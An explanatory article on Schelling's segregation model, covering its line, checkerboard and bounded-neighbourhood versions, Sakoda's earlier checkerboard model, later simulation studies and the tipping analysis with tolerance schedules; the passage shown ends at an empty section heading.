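# Schelling's segregation model and its extension to threshold-utility games on graphs

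## What is Schelling's segregation model?

Schelling's segregation model is a simple model of how two groups of people can come to live apart through individual choices. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed it in the late 1960s, working by hand with coins on a board and rows of symbols on a page. Each person in the model stays put if enough of their neighbours belong to their own group, and moves otherwise. Schelling found that people who ask only that half their neighbours be like themselves often end up in blocks where nearly everybody is alike. Computer scientists have since recast the model as a game on a network and proved theorems about when people stop moving and how well they fare when they do.

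In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how much separation individual choices can produce on their own. He used churches to show why this is hard to tell by observing who worships where, since different causes can produce the same pattern. White Americans might bar black Americans from their church, in which case the separation is organised. If black people happen to be Baptists and white people Methodists, the two groups will worship apart without anyone intending it. The same separation can also arise because each person feels more comfortable among others of the same colour.

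Schelling distinguished three main sources of segregation. The first is organised action, from law and coercion to quiet exclusion. The second is economic sorting, which separates rich from poor. Because income in the United States is correlated with colour, this sorting would keep black and white households from mixing at random even if nobody considered colour when choosing a home. The third is individual choice that takes account of colour, and Schelling studied only this one. He did not claim it was the most powerful. He allowed that his subject "might be put in third place", because organised segregation raises questions of civil rights and economic segregation raises questions of equity, but he thought it still deserved attention because segregation was so serious a matter.

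Schelling also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate these sources of segregation. Parents who choose a district for its schools are also choosing neighbours who care about schools. Some house-hunters treat dark skin as a sign of poverty. An income gap might start a separation that choices based on colour then complete, and the separation might remain after the gap closes. The model alone therefore shows what individual choice can produce, but not how much of a city's segregation came from it. The same reasoning applies to any two groups, such as Schelling's examples of boys and girls or officers and enlisted men, as long as everyone belongs to exactly one group and people can see which.

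### One agent and its eight neighbours

The literature calls the people in the model *agents*, and the group an agent belongs to its *type*. Picture an agent of type A on a square of a large checkerboard, with somebody on each of the eight squares around it:

```
A   B   B
B  (A)  A
A   B   B
```

Three of the eight neighbours are As and five are Bs. The *like-neighbour share* is the fraction of an agent's neighbours that are of its own type, here 3/8. Empty squares and the agent itself do not count. (Schelling sometimes included the agent, which turns a demand for four like neighbours out of eight into a demand for five out of nine, a bare majority.) The *threshold*, written τ, is the smallest like-neighbour share at which an agent is *content*; below it, the agent is *discontent*. The agent in the middle is content if τ = 1/3 but discontent if τ = 1/2.

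Now suppose that τ is 1/2 and that two of the B neighbours leave and are not replaced. The share rises to 3/6, and the agent becomes content without having moved. If one of the A neighbours had left instead, the share would have fallen to 2/7. Each departure or arrival changes the shares of the agents around it, so a move that satisfies one agent can make others discontent. If all eight neighbours leave, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) treat such an isolated agent as discontent in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, an early version of the model as a game.

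A *placement* assigns every agent to a place, with at most one agent in each. Agents change the placement by a *jump*, in which one agent moves to an empty place, or a *swap*, in which two agents exchange places. Suppose the A agent in the middle again has a share of 3/8. If it jumps to an empty square with three As and two Bs around it, its share rises to 3/5. On a full board, it can only swap. If a distant B agent has five As and three Bs around it, that agent's share is also 3/8. Swapping would raise both shares to 5/8, so both agents would agree to it. Two agents of the same type would never both agree to swap, because each takes over the other's surroundings, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

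An *improving move* is a jump that makes the jumping agent strictly better off, or a swap that makes both agents strictly better off. Whether an agent is better off depends on its utility function; in the simplest versions, a content agent cannot improve further. A placement with no improving moves is an *equilibrium*, called a jump equilibrium or a swap equilibrium depending on which moves the game allows. *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (2021) follows the convention that swap games fill every place and jump games leave some empty.

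An equilibrium can contain discontent agents if they have nowhere better to go. Schelling noticed that there might be no suitable square for some agents, although with the numbers he used there usually was one. He did not say what agents without a suitable square do. In *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a history of the model, Hegselmann (2017) finds it most plausible that Schelling meant them to stay where they are.

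Schelling's own movement rule also differs from the one that many later papers attribute to him. Chauhan and colleagues describe discontent agents who swap places with a randomly chosen discontent agent of the other type or jump to a random empty spot. In Schelling's experiments, a discontent agent moves to the nearest place that meets its demand, and agents never swap. Theorems about random swaps therefore concern a close variant of Schelling's original procedure.

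### Lines, rings and boards as graphs

A *graph* consists of points, called *vertices*, and *edges* that join some pairs of them. Two vertices are adjacent if an edge joins them. In the graph versions of the model, each agent occupies a vertex, and its neighbours are the agents on adjacent vertices. The *degree* of a vertex, written Δ, is the number of vertices adjacent to it, and a graph is *regular* if all its vertices have the same degree.

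Houses along a road form a graph in which each house has degree 2, except the two at the ends, which have degree 1. Joining the ends of the road gives a ring, which is regular with Δ = 2. A checkerboard becomes a graph when edges join each square to all the squares it touches, including diagonally. Interior squares then have degree 8, the four corner squares have degree 3, and the other squares along the sides have degree 5. Mathematicians often join the board's left side to its right and its top to its bottom, which gives every square degree 8. Several later theorems assume a regular graph, so they apply to this wrapped board but not to Schelling's.

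Agents may also care about others further away. The *window*, w, is the maximum number of steps from an agent to a place in its neighbourhood. Schelling's agents on the line looked at four neighbours on each side, so w = 4. On the wrapped board, a window of 1 covers 8 squares, a window of 2 covers 24 and a window of 3 covers 48. Keeping w = 1 and adding edges can have the same effect. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (2023) does this with wrapped grids, connecting each vertex to all others in a surrounding square of side 3, 5 or 7.

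Whether someone is in a minority can depend on the window, the set of neighbours counted. Schelling's example was a dinner table with men and women in alternate seats. If a man counts only the people on either side of him, both are women and his like-neighbour share is 0. If he counts two people on each side, two are women and two are men, so his share is 1/2. If he also counts himself, widening the window in this way moves him from a minority of one-third to a majority of three-fifths.

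In Schelling's one-dimensional model, an agent moved by squeezing in between two others, and everyone else shifted along the line to make room, so a place was only a position relative to other agents. Schelling could find no convenient rule for who should make way in two dimensions, so he used a board with fixed squares and left 25 to 30 per cent of them empty to give agents a real choice of where to go. The graph versions also use fixed places, as the board does, instead of the line's relative positions.

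### Two models of a neighbourhood

Everything described so far belongs to what Schelling called the spatial proximity model, in which each agent is at the centre of its own neighbourhood. These neighbourhoods overlap, but no two are identical, and all agents of one type make the same demand. Today, "the Schelling model" usually means the checkerboard form of this model.

Schelling's second model, the *bounded-neighbourhood model*, has one neighbourhood with a boundary that everybody recognises. Each person is either inside or outside and cares only about the ratio of the two groups inside, regardless of where in the area their members live. The model fits a church, a club or an occupation at least as well as a block of houses. Schelling let individuals differ widely in how much of the other group they would tolerate, and he used the model to study *tipping*, the self-reinforcing departure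 of one group once the other's presence passes some level.

Two groups that share a single bounded neighbourhood cannot both be in the majority, so if every member of both groups insists on it, only complete separation will satisfy them. In the spatial model, each agent has its own neighbourhood, which makes the same demand much easier to meet. For example, if blocks of five As and five Bs alternate around a long ring and each agent looks four places to each side, every agent has exactly four like neighbours out of eight. Counting itself, each agent is in a majority of five to four, although the two types are equal in number and live side by side. The agents' demands alone therefore do not force separation in the spatial model, and the explanation must come from how agents move.

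In the bounded model, Schelling gave each person an upper limit on the ratio of the other group to their own, and called this limit "tolerance". A higher limit means a more easy-going person. Someone with a limit of 2, for example, will accept two neighbours of the other group for each one of their own, and so will live in a one-third minority. In general, a limit of r corresponds to a smallest acceptable own-group share of 1/(1 + r). Chauhan and colleagues use "tolerance parameter" for τ, the smallest acceptable share of like neighbours, and *Schelling Games on Graphs* (2019) uses "tolerance threshold" in the same sense, so in both papers a larger number means a more demanding agent, the reverse of Schelling's scale.

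Other papers use "tolerance" in still other senses. In *Schelling Games with Continuous Types*, agents become more tolerant as the cutoff that determines whom they accept as a friend rises. In *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (2022), tolerant agents are those whose utility peaks at a like-neighbour share of one half or less. The claim that more tolerance brings less segregation can therefore be true in one paper and false in another without contradiction. "Threshold" is a safer word, as long as it always means the smallest like-neighbour share with which an agent is content.

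### Publication, and an earlier checkerboard

Schelling set out both the spatial model and the bounded-neighbourhood model in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. A six-page article with the same title appeared in the *American Economic Review* in the same month, May 1969. It presented the line and the bounded neighbourhood but not the checkerboard, which first appeared in a journal in Schelling's long 1971 paper. According to Hegselmann, that paper is essentially the RAND memorandum without its preface. Most readers met the model later, through a shortened version in Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Schelling complained in 2006 that people cited the book and so overlooked some of his results, including those for agents who strongly prefer neighbours of the other type.

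James Sakoda, an American social psychologist of Japanese descent, developed an earlier checkerboard model that was later almost entirely forgotten. During the Second World War, the United States government confined him in camps with the rest of the West Coast's Japanese American population, and he did his doctoral research there. His 1949 University of California dissertation describes a checkerboard model of social interaction in a five-page appendix. Sakoda published a developed version in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Schelling's paper appeared in the second issue.

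In Sakoda's published model, two groups of six pieces move about a board, usually eight squares by eight. Each piece has one attitude towards its own group and another towards the other group, normally +1, 0 or −1. To judge a square, a piece takes its attitude towards every other piece on the board, divides each by the square root of the distance to that piece, and adds up the results. It then moves to the best square within reach, usually one step away. Schelling's agents look only at the squares around them, and they stop as soon as a place is good enough. Changing the attitudes in Sakoda's model lets it represent many social situations besides segregation. One of its results is close to Schelling's theme. Pieces that dislike the other group and are indifferent to their own end up about as separated as pieces that dislike the other group and like their own.

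Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, in a certain sense, an instance of Sakoda's. Under the attitudes that Sakoda labelled "segregation", each piece has an attitude of +1 towards its own group and −1 towards the other. If only the eight surrounding squares count, all with equal weight, a piece's total is the number of like neighbours minus the number of unlike ones. A piece that is satisfied with any total of at least 0 is therefore satisfied exactly when at least half its neighbours are like itself, which is the rule for Schelling's agent with τ = 1/2.

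The construction keeps Sakoda's attitudes but replaces his view of the whole board and his rule of seeking the best square. Hegselmann accepts that anyone who thinks those features essential will reject the claim. The construction is also less simple for other thresholds. An agent with n neighbours and threshold τ needs a total of at least (2τ − 1)n. With τ = 1/3, this is −2 for an agent with six neighbours and −1 for an agent with three, so no single minimum total works for every agent on the board.

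Sakoda had a checkerboard model about twenty years before Schelling did, but Hegselmann finds that neither man did anything wrong. Neither had a practical way to discover the other's early work, because Sakoda's was in an appendix to an unpublished dissertation and Schelling's was in a memorandum that circulated in duplicated copies. Schelling's 1971 paper was very probably in production before libraries held Sakoda's article. The case for independent invention is circumstantial, but nothing in the record counts against it. Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's article in the ten years after it appeared. Hegselmann attributes this neglect partly to Schelling's greater eminence and partly to computation. Sakoda's calculations required a computer, which few people had access to at the time, while anyone could try Schelling's model with a handful of coins.

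## How do mild preferences produce separated groups?

Schelling's first demonstration can be done by hand. He turned 70 random digits into a row of 70 people, with odd digits as one type and even digits as the other, and happened to get 35 of each. He called the types stars and zeros, written as X and o in the rows below. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side (w = 4), to be of their own type (τ = 1/2). People near the ends have fewer neighbours and want at least half of those to be of their own type.

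```
Start
oXoooXXoXooXXooXXXoXXoXXooXXooXXooXXoXoXooXXXoXXoooooXXXoooXooXXoXoXXo

After one round
ooooooooXXXXoXXXXXXXXXooooXXoooXoXoXXXoXXXXXXXXXooooooooooooooooXXXXXX

End
ooooooooXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXooooooooooXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXooooooooooooooooXXXXXX
```

Twelve stars and 14 zeros are discontent at the start, 26 agents in all. (In 1969, Schelling had marked only 24 in the same row.) The 26 take turns from left to right. Each discontent agent moves to the nearest point where half its neighbours would be like itself, with distance measured by the number of agents it passes. An agent that has become content before its turn stays put. Agents that become discontent along the way wait until the original 26 have had their turns.

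The star second from the left moves first, because only one of its five neighbours is a star. It passes six people and stops between a zero and a star, where it has two stars on each side. The star that began in sixth place has three stars among its eight neighbours, one too few, so it passes three people and stands next to the star that moved first. The star that began in seventh place then joins them. Now five zeros stand together at the left end, with four stars beside them. The next zero has those four stars to its left and only two zeros among its eight neighbours, so it passes the stars and joins the five zeros.

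These moves also affect agents that have not moved. The zero that began in eleventh place had exactly four zeros among its neighbours and was content. It now has two and will have to move later. The star in twelfth place, one of the original 26, had three stars among its neighbours and now has five, so it stays where it is.

Eight people are newly discontent after the first round. A second round leaves everybody content, in six clusters of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people, an average of about 12. (Those sizes make 36 stars and 34 zeros, so Schelling must have miscopied a symbol.) Adding up everyone's neighbours gives 540, of whom 440 (81.5%) are the same type as the person they neighbour. The 40 people within four places of one of the five boundaries between clusters have unlike neighbours, and the other 30 have none.

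A row of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, with four like neighbours out of eight, and so would a row of alternating pairs. The movement rule does not lead to such mixed rows because each mover goes to a spot where its own type has already gathered by chance.

Schelling repeated the exercise with another 72 digits. Thirty people were discontent, and one round of moves again produced six clusters. Further trials produced results ranging from five clusters averaging 14 people to eight averaging 9 or 10. When people looked at only three neighbours on each side, the clusters shrank to 7 or 8 people on average, about twice the minimum of four that would have satisfied them.

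### The same rule on a board

On a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, Schelling scattered 138 agents at random and left the other 70 squares empty. Each agent looked at the eight squares around it and again wanted at least half its neighbours to be of its own type. Twenty-five stars and 18 zeros were discontent. On average, 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars, about what a random scatter should give.

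Schelling then moved the discontented agents to the nearest satisfactory squares, working outwards from the centre, until nobody wanted to move. The average share of like neighbours rose to about five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars. The number of agents with no unlike neighbour rose from 13, about 10%, to 54, about 40%. The neighbour count matched that of an endless board tiled with alternating seven-by-seven blocks of stars and zeros. When Schelling started again from the same scatter but worked from the upper left corner, the separation was sharper still, and two-thirds of the agents had no unlike neighbour. The order of moves changed where each type ended up, but both runs ended in separation. As on the line, mixed patterns such as a checkerboard of single agents or of two-by-two blocks would have satisfied everyone.

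### Why one move leads to another

Suppose a star has two stars and six zeros around it and moves to a square with four of each. The two stars it leaves behind each lose a like neighbour, while the six zeros each lose an unlike one. At the new square, four stars gain a like neighbour and four zeros gain an unlike one. The old neighbourhood is now less attractive to stars and the new one less attractive to zeros. Any agent that was only just content may now have to move, and its move will affect others in the same way. Each agent considers only its current neighbourhood and doesn't anticipate these effects.

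Whether a mixed placement survives therefore depends on whether the first few moves set off more. Shin and Sayama (2014), in *Theoretical investigation on the Schelling's critical neighborhood demand*, calculated the critical threshold as the demand at which one migration starts a chain reaction of others. Their result agreed well with simulations. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, reached the same explanation by simulating 54 variants of the rules. When the population segregated at moderate demands, a few initially discontented agents had moved and made their new neighbourhoods unsatisfactory to others.

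Schelling found that separation was slight when agents wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When they wanted half or more, the ratio was above four to one. He gave three reasons for so steep a rise between demands of about 35% and 50%:

- More agents are discontent at the start. If an agent has six neighbours, each equally likely to be of either type, the chance that it is discontent is 11% when it wants a third and 34% when it wants half.
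- Each move concentrates the types more. A more demanding agent settles among more of its own type, and it also becomes an additional like neighbour to each of them.
- Each move dislodges more agents who were content before, because more of them are close to their limit.

The three effects compound, since every dislodged agent makes a concentrating move of its own.

Schelling warned that his samples were "too small, so far, to allow serious generalizations". He had worked by hand and eye, without keeping strictly to any order of moves. Large simulations support his main finding but put the critical threshold lower. On boards of about 100 by 100 squares, Boke and colleagues found that outcomes under Schelling's own rule switched from mixed to segregated at a threshold of about 0.3.

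Benenson and Hatna (2009), in *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics*, found that an even weaker preference can produce segregation. In their simulations, 98% of the squares were occupied, and at every step each agent had a 1% chance of looking for a new home for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Over 500,000 steps, populations segregated when agents wanted two like neighbours in eight, but stayed mixed when they wanted only one. Schelling's agents stopped moving once they were all content, so a population with mild preferences could settle while still fairly mixed, whereas occasional unrelated moves keep disturbing such an arrangement.

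Very strong demands can prevent segregation. A random arrangement has hardly any places where, say, 80% of the neighbours are of one type. Boke and colleagues found that if agents accept nothing less, most of them stay where they are, discontent, and the board remains mixed. Segregation returned when agents could also move to a place that was merely better than their current one. The all-or-nothing rule prevents segregation because it gives agents no reason to improve their surroundings step by step.

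### When one group is small

To see what happens to a minority, Schelling removed 17 of the 35 zeros from his first row by rolling a die. All 18 remaining zeros were discontent, along with three stars. After one round the zeros had gathered into a single cluster, with 15 stars on one side and 20 on the other.

The minority becomes more concentrated as it shrinks because an agent that wants half its neighbours to be like itself can only settle where at least four of eight consecutive people are already its own type. In a random row split equally between two types, a stretch of eight has at least four of a given type 64% of the time. If that type is a tenth of the population, the chance is about half of 1%. The minority has to converge on these few spots, which Schelling called growth nodes. He estimated that a 10% minority with this preference would form clusters averaging more than 100 people,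 provided the row was long enough to contain any growth nodes.

Limiting how far people can travel helps such a minority. Many of its members then cannot reach a place where half their neighbours would be like themselves, so Schelling let them settle for the nearest place where three out of eight would be. Such places are more common, and others of the same type soon join those who settle there. Everyone ends up with at least the half they wanted, after a shorter journey than if all had been free to travel. The restriction has the same effect as an agreement to settle together, which the agents cannot make.

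When stars on the board outnumbered zeros two to one and everyone wanted at least two like neighbours, the ratio of like to unlike neighbours rose from 1:2 to 2:1 for zeros and from 2:1 to 4:1 for stars. Schelling also tried a very undemanding minority. Fifteen zeros among five times as many stars wanted only two other zeros in the surrounding 24 squares, while the stars objected if zeros made up more than a third of their neighbours. At the start only one star was discontent, but 11 zeros had to move. They had few places to go, so they clustered densely enough to drive stars away. In the end, zeros made up almost three-quarters of the neighbours in the eight squares around a zero.

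Benenson and Hatna's longer simulations qualify Schelling's claim that a smaller minority means more segregation at any given demand. The threshold for complete separation did not depend on the minority's size. Below that threshold, unequal groups could settle into a lasting third pattern, in which part of the majority lives by itself and the rest shares an area with the whole minority. When the minority was a quarter of the population, this happened at demands of about 5 to 10 like neighbours in the 48 surrounding squares. The two types were scattered at random inside the shared area, where the minority's share was larger than in the whole city. The smaller the minority, the wider the range of demands that produced this pattern.

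### Unequal demands and crowding

Two groups can end up similarly isolated even when one is nearly twice as demanding as the other. Schelling tested this with 72 stars and 77 zeros. A star with eight neighbours wanted four of them to be stars, while a zero with eight neighbours wanted only two to be zeros. The stars finished with 2.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, and the zeros with 2.0.

Separation is mutual, since any star that neighbours a zero is also that zero's neighbour. On a full board with equal numbers, the two groups' ratios would be identical. With empty squares, they can differ only because one group lives more densely than the other. The stars averaged 5.35 neighbours each and the zeros 4.55. Within the boundaries Schelling drew around the two territories, 17% of the stars' squares and 37% of the zeros' were empty.

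Minorities crowd together in the same way. In the two-to-one experiment, about 83% of the squares in the minority's territory were occupied, against 64% in the majority's. Schelling did not expect this result, and he was cautious about applying it to housing because the model leaves out incomes, family sizes and the price of space.

Two groups can separate even if only one of them cares who its neighbours are. Benenson and Hatna cite simulations by Portugali and colleagues in which one type reacted to its neighbours and the other was fully tolerant, and the two still segregated.

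### Wider neighbourhoods

Schelling thought that agents who looked further would segregate less, at least when demands were moderate and the groups were nearly equal in size, but he doubted that this would hold for stronger demands. In *Role of 'Vision' in Neighbourhood Racial Segregation*, Laurie and Jaggi (2003) tested the idea by varying how far agents could see on a 50-by-50 board with wrapped edges. They measured segregation on a scale where 0 is a random scatter and 1 is complete separation.

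Counting more neighbours increased segregation when agents wanted more than about 35% of their neighbours to be like themselves, and reduced it when they wanted less. When agents wanted half, segregation rose from 0.62 with four neighbours to 0.97 with 60. When they wanted only 30%, Laurie and Jaggi found that it fell to 0.16 with 24 neighbours and 0.03 with 60.

When two equal groups are placed at random, a large neighbourhood is nearly always close to half and half, so over 99% of agents with 60 neighbours start with at least the 30% of like neighbours they want. The few who move disturb hardly anyone. If agents want half, many are discontent whatever the neighbourhood size, and in larger neighbourhoods each move changes the shares of more people. In small neighbourhoods, different thresholds can also require the same number of like neighbours. An agent with four neighbours wants two like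 ones whether its threshold is 0.35 or 0.5, so segregation barely changed over that range. With 60 neighbours, it rose very rapidly between 0.32 and 0.36.

Laurie and Jaggi concluded that a modest fall in demands, combined with a wider view, could keep a city integrated. Fossett and Waren (2005) disputed how general this was, reporting findings that qualified the claim and in some cases contradicted it. Benenson and Hatna's results also suggest caution. With 24 neighbours, their populations segregated at a demand of only 5 in 24, or 21%, well below the 30% at which Laurie and Jaggi's stayed largely mixed. Integration of this kind seems to depend on people staying put once they are content, but real households often move anyway.

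### Seeking company, and seeking a mixture

Schelling also modelled "congregationist" agents, which had no objection to the other type. Each wanted three like neighbours in the eight squares around it, or two out of five at the edge of the board, and treated unlike neighbours the same as empty squares. Away from the edge, an agent could be satisfied with five unlike neighbours. Even so, the average like-neighbour share ended just above 75%, and 38% of agents had no unlike neighbour, nearly the same as when every agent insisted on half. An observer who saw only the final pattern could not tell whether the agents had been avoiding the other type or looking for their own.

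This result is weaker on larger boards. In *Schelling's Segregation Model*, Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss (2009) ran more than nine thousand simulations in which agents wanted a fixed number of like neighbours. When agents wanted three and a third of the squares were empty, an 8 by 8 board usually separated into two clusters, but a 100 by 100 board ended with about 55. The simulations started from a slightly disturbed checkerboard, where most agents had one more like neighbour than the three they wanted, and large parts of it survived. When agents wanted four, most had none to spare, and compact clusters formed. At least around 40% of agents were then completely surrounded by their own type, with no empty squares next to them, compared with roughly 10% when agents wanted three. More empty squares increased clustering when agents wanted three like neighbours and reduced it when they wanted four.

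Schelling's small boards exaggerate how far separation extends across a city. *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* (2009) reports that runs under his original rule stop with clusters that are large but finite, so strictly speaking no large-scale segregation occurs.

Finally, Schelling gave agents an upper limit as well as a lower one. An agent with eight neighbours wanted at least three and at most six to be of its own group. In a second version, an agent most preferred five neighbours of its own group out of eight, then four or six, then three or seven. The group marked by zeros was a little over half the size of the group marked by stars. Both versions took far more moves to settle than the earlier experiments, and more agents had to move. Schelling thought more of them might never find a satisfactory place.

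The final patterns looked different from the segregated ones but were just as far from random. The stars had to share the few zeros there were, and the zeros tended to spread out in long lines instead of forming compact blocks. Where one type had settled densely, the area emptied from the middle because agents there had too many like neighbours. Neither type moved into the gap, and the agents around its edge stayed because they had neighbours of the other type.

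## When does a neighbourhood tip?

In the bounded-neighbourhood model, Schelling assumed that everybody prefers the neighbourhood to the alternatives and lives there unless the ratio of the other group to their own exceeds their personal limit. People who leave come back if the ratio falls back within their limit. Everyone knows the current ratio, but nobody forecasts how it will change. A person's limit also depends on the alternatives, so someone who seems intolerant may simply be happier than other people with the places available elsewhere.

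### From a tolerance schedule to a curve

A tolerance schedule lists the limits of a group's members from the most tolerant to the least. Schelling's groups were white and black residents, here called reds and blues. His first schedule is a straight line. In a group of 100 reds, the most tolerant accepts two blues for every red, the fiftieth accepts one, and the last accepts none. For a group of N members with top ratio a, the nth member's limit is a(1 − n/N).

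Suppose the n most tolerant reds live in the neighbourhood. The nth is the least tolerant of them, so if that person is content, all of them are. Multiplying the nth person's limit by the number of reds gives the largest number of blues that all n reds will accept:

a · n(1 − n/N)

This is a parabola in n that is zero when n is 0 or N and peaks at aN/4 when half the group is present. If a = 2 and N = 100, then 25 reds accept 37.5 blues, 50 accept 50, 75 accept 37.5, and 90 accept 18. When there are few reds, even a high ratio of blues to reds allows few blues. A nearly complete group also accepts few because it includes the least tolerant reds.

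This derivation requires the reds present to be the most tolerant ones. Schelling ensured this by assuming that the least tolerant leave first and the most tolerant enter first. *Schelling Redux* (Dokumacı and Sandholm, 2007) formalises the model without that restriction and shows that a much simpler system still captures its key properties.

### Who enters and who leaves

Each possible mixture is a point on a graph with the number of reds on the horizontal axis and the number of blues on the vertical axis. The reds' curve is an arch with its base on the horizontal axis, and the blues' curve is a similar arch with its base on the vertical axis. When a mixture lies inside a group's curve, all the group's members in the neighbourhood are content and some of those outside would be content there too, so more of them enter. When it lies outside the curve, the group's least tolerant members leave.

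| Where the mixture lies | Reds | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Inside both curves | enter | enter |
| Inside the reds' curve only | enter | leave |
| Inside the blues' curve only | leave | enter |
| Outside both curves | leave | leave |

A mixture inside both curves satisfies everyone who lives there, but it also attracts newcomers, usually more from one group than the other. Once that group's numbers exceed what the other will accept, a few members of the other group leave. Those who stay are in a smaller minority, so more of them leave. Outside both curves, both groups leave until the mixture falls inside one group's curve. That group then starts to return while the other continues to leave. In both regions, the outcome can depend on which group moves faster.

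### Two equal groups

If both groups have N members and the same top ratio a, their curves are mirror images and cross where the two numbers are equal. Setting n = a · n(1 − n/N) gives n = N(1 − 1/a). With a = 5 and N = 100, the curves cross at 80 reds and 80 blues. The 20 least tolerant members of each group stay away, and the eightieth most tolerant member accepts a ratio of at most one to one.

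If one red enters the 80–80 mixture and one blue leaves, the 81 reds accept about 77 blues (81 × 5 × 0.19). There are 79, so some reds leave. The 79 blues accept about 83 reds and there are only 81, so more blues enter. The mixture returns to 80–80.

With a = 2, the curves cross at 50–50, and the same disturbance grows. The 51 reds accept just under 50 blues and face only 49, so more reds enter. The 49 blues also accept just under 50 reds, but they face 51, so some blues leave. This continues until only reds remain.

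The difference comes from the slope of the reds' curve, which is the change in the number of blues the reds accept when one more red arrives. This slope is a(1 − 2n/N), which equals 2 − a at the crossing. In the disturbance above, the number of blues present falls by one, so the reds retreat only if the number they accept falls by more than one. The slope must therefore be below −1, which means that a must exceed 3. A disturbance that adds people to both groups is easier to correct, so it sets no stricter condition. At a = 3, the most tolerant person in each group would accept being in a minority of one quarter, and the median person would accept a minority of two fifths.

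When a = 5, the neighbourhood has three stable outcomes: all red, all blue, and a mixture of 80 reds and 80 blues. Schelling found that it moves to the mixture from any starting point with slightly over 40% of each group present. But if one group has the neighbourhood to itself, it reaches the mixture only if more than a quarter of the other group enters together. Nobody will enter first, because the first blue among 100 reds would face a ratio of 100 to 1, and even the most tolerant blue accepts only 5 to 1.

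### When one group is larger

Schelling's first worked example had 100 reds and 50 blues, both with a top ratio of 2. Some mixtures satisfy everyone present. With 25 of each colour, for instance, the blues accept up to 25 reds and the reds accept up to 37 blues. But more reds are then willing to move in, and the next one to arrive makes some blues leave. The curves cross only once, at about 22 reds and 34 blues, and that mixture is unstable. The only stable outcomes are all red and all blue.

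Raising both top ratios to 5, which was enough for a stable mixture of equal groups, does not produce one here. Schelling concluded that if two groups have similar schedules, a stable mixture becomes less likely as their sizes diverge, and that it generally requires the minority to be the more tolerant group.

Haw and Hogan (2017), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganized segregation*, worked out how much more tolerant. They wrote the model as two differential equations, where X and Y are the numbers of reds and blues as fractions of the full red group, k is the size of the red group divided by that of the blue group, and a and b are the top ratios of the reds and the blues:

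dX/dt = X[aX(1 − X) − Y]

dY/dt = Y[bY(1 − kY) − X]

Each bracket is the number of the other group's members that a group would accept minus the number present, so the group grows inside its curve and shrinks outside it. The equations also determine how fast each group moves, which Schelling had not specified. *Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* (2024) corrects a scaling error in Haw and Hogan's analysis, but the qualitative results stay the same.

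Haw and Hogan found that a stable mixture requires ak > 3. Exchanging the roles of the groups gives a matching condition for the minority, b > 3k. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its most tolerant member must accept a ratio above 1.5, and the minority's most tolerant member must accept one above 6.

Meeting both conditions is not always enough. With 100 reds, 50 blues and a = 2, Haw and Hogan's full formula requires b to exceed 6.75. At b = 8, the neighbourhood can settle at 75 reds and 37 or 38 blues.

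In some cases, the same formula also sets an upper limit on one group's top ratio. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and the reds' top ratio is 3.5. A stable mixture exists only if the blues' top ratio is between about 3.2 and 4.8. Above that range, so many blues are willing to enter that they drive the reds out. Haw and Hogan found the same effect with curved schedules, where making every member of one group at least as tolerant as before could eliminate a stable mixture.

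### Capping numbers, and the use of intolerant people

A limit on how many of one group may enter can preserve a mixture that would otherwise collapse. With 100 reds and 50 blues, and top ratios of 5 for both groups, the blues present never all accept more than 62 reds. Reds keep entering past that number, so the blues leave. If at most 40 reds may enter, the neighbourhood settles at 40 reds and 40 blues. The 40 reds would accept up to 120 blues, and the 40 blues accept exactly 40 reds. If a forty-first blue arrives, the 41 accept only about 37 reds, so a blue leaves. If one of the 40 blues leaves, the remaining 39 accept about 43 reds, so another blue enters.

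The cap does not help if there are too few blues to begin with. Ten blues also accept exactly 40 reds, but nine accept only about 37, so if the number of blues falls below ten, they all leave. Haw and Hogan showed that when a cap creates new mixtures, only the one with more of the uncapped group is stable.

Schelling thought that his first example, with top ratios of 2, would need a cap on both groups. A cap on the reds alone can work, but only within a narrow range. With a cap of 24 reds, for example, a mix of 24 reds and 30 blues is stable. The 30 blues accept exactly 24 reds, and the 24 reds accept up to 36 blues. A 31st blue would leave, and if there were only 29, another would enter. Haw and Hogan's general condition for caps also covers this case.

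Limiting the total number of residents has a weaker effect. Several mixtures can then persist, but ordinary turnover may shift the neighbourhood from one to another until it reaches a ratio that one group will not accept. Limiting the ratio of the groups can produce a stable mixture, depending on the curves.

In the 40–40 example, suppose there is no cap but the 60 least tolerant reds refuse to live with any blues. They stay away, and the result is the same as if a rule had excluded them. Making some reds less tolerant can therefore make a mixture stable. But if all the reds become less tolerant, the 40 most tolerant may no longer accept the blues either, and then the stable mixture does not appear.

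Schelling gave an extreme example of how poorly overall tolerance predicts mixing. In the first case, two groups are equal in size and everyone accepts a ratio of up to 1.1. When everyone is present, the ratio is 1, so nobody leaves, and the mixture is stable, but only against small disturbances. In the second case, the most tolerant tenth of each group have limits of 9 or more, the more tolerant half have limits of at least 1.8, and the least tolerant person has a limit of 0.9. About four-fifths of the people are more tolerant than in the first case, but no mixture is stable. When everyone is present, the least tolerant leave, and the rest of their group are not tolerant enough to stop the decline that follows.

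Schelling pointed out that the same schedule fits people who like mixed neighbourhoods but will leave if their own group becomes too small a minority. Their limit is the point at which they dislike being so outnumbered more than they like the mixture. The curves use only these limits, so the results are the same whether or not people want to live apart. The model does not cover people who would leave a neighbourhood because it had too few of the other group.

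### Tipping in a neighbourhood of houses

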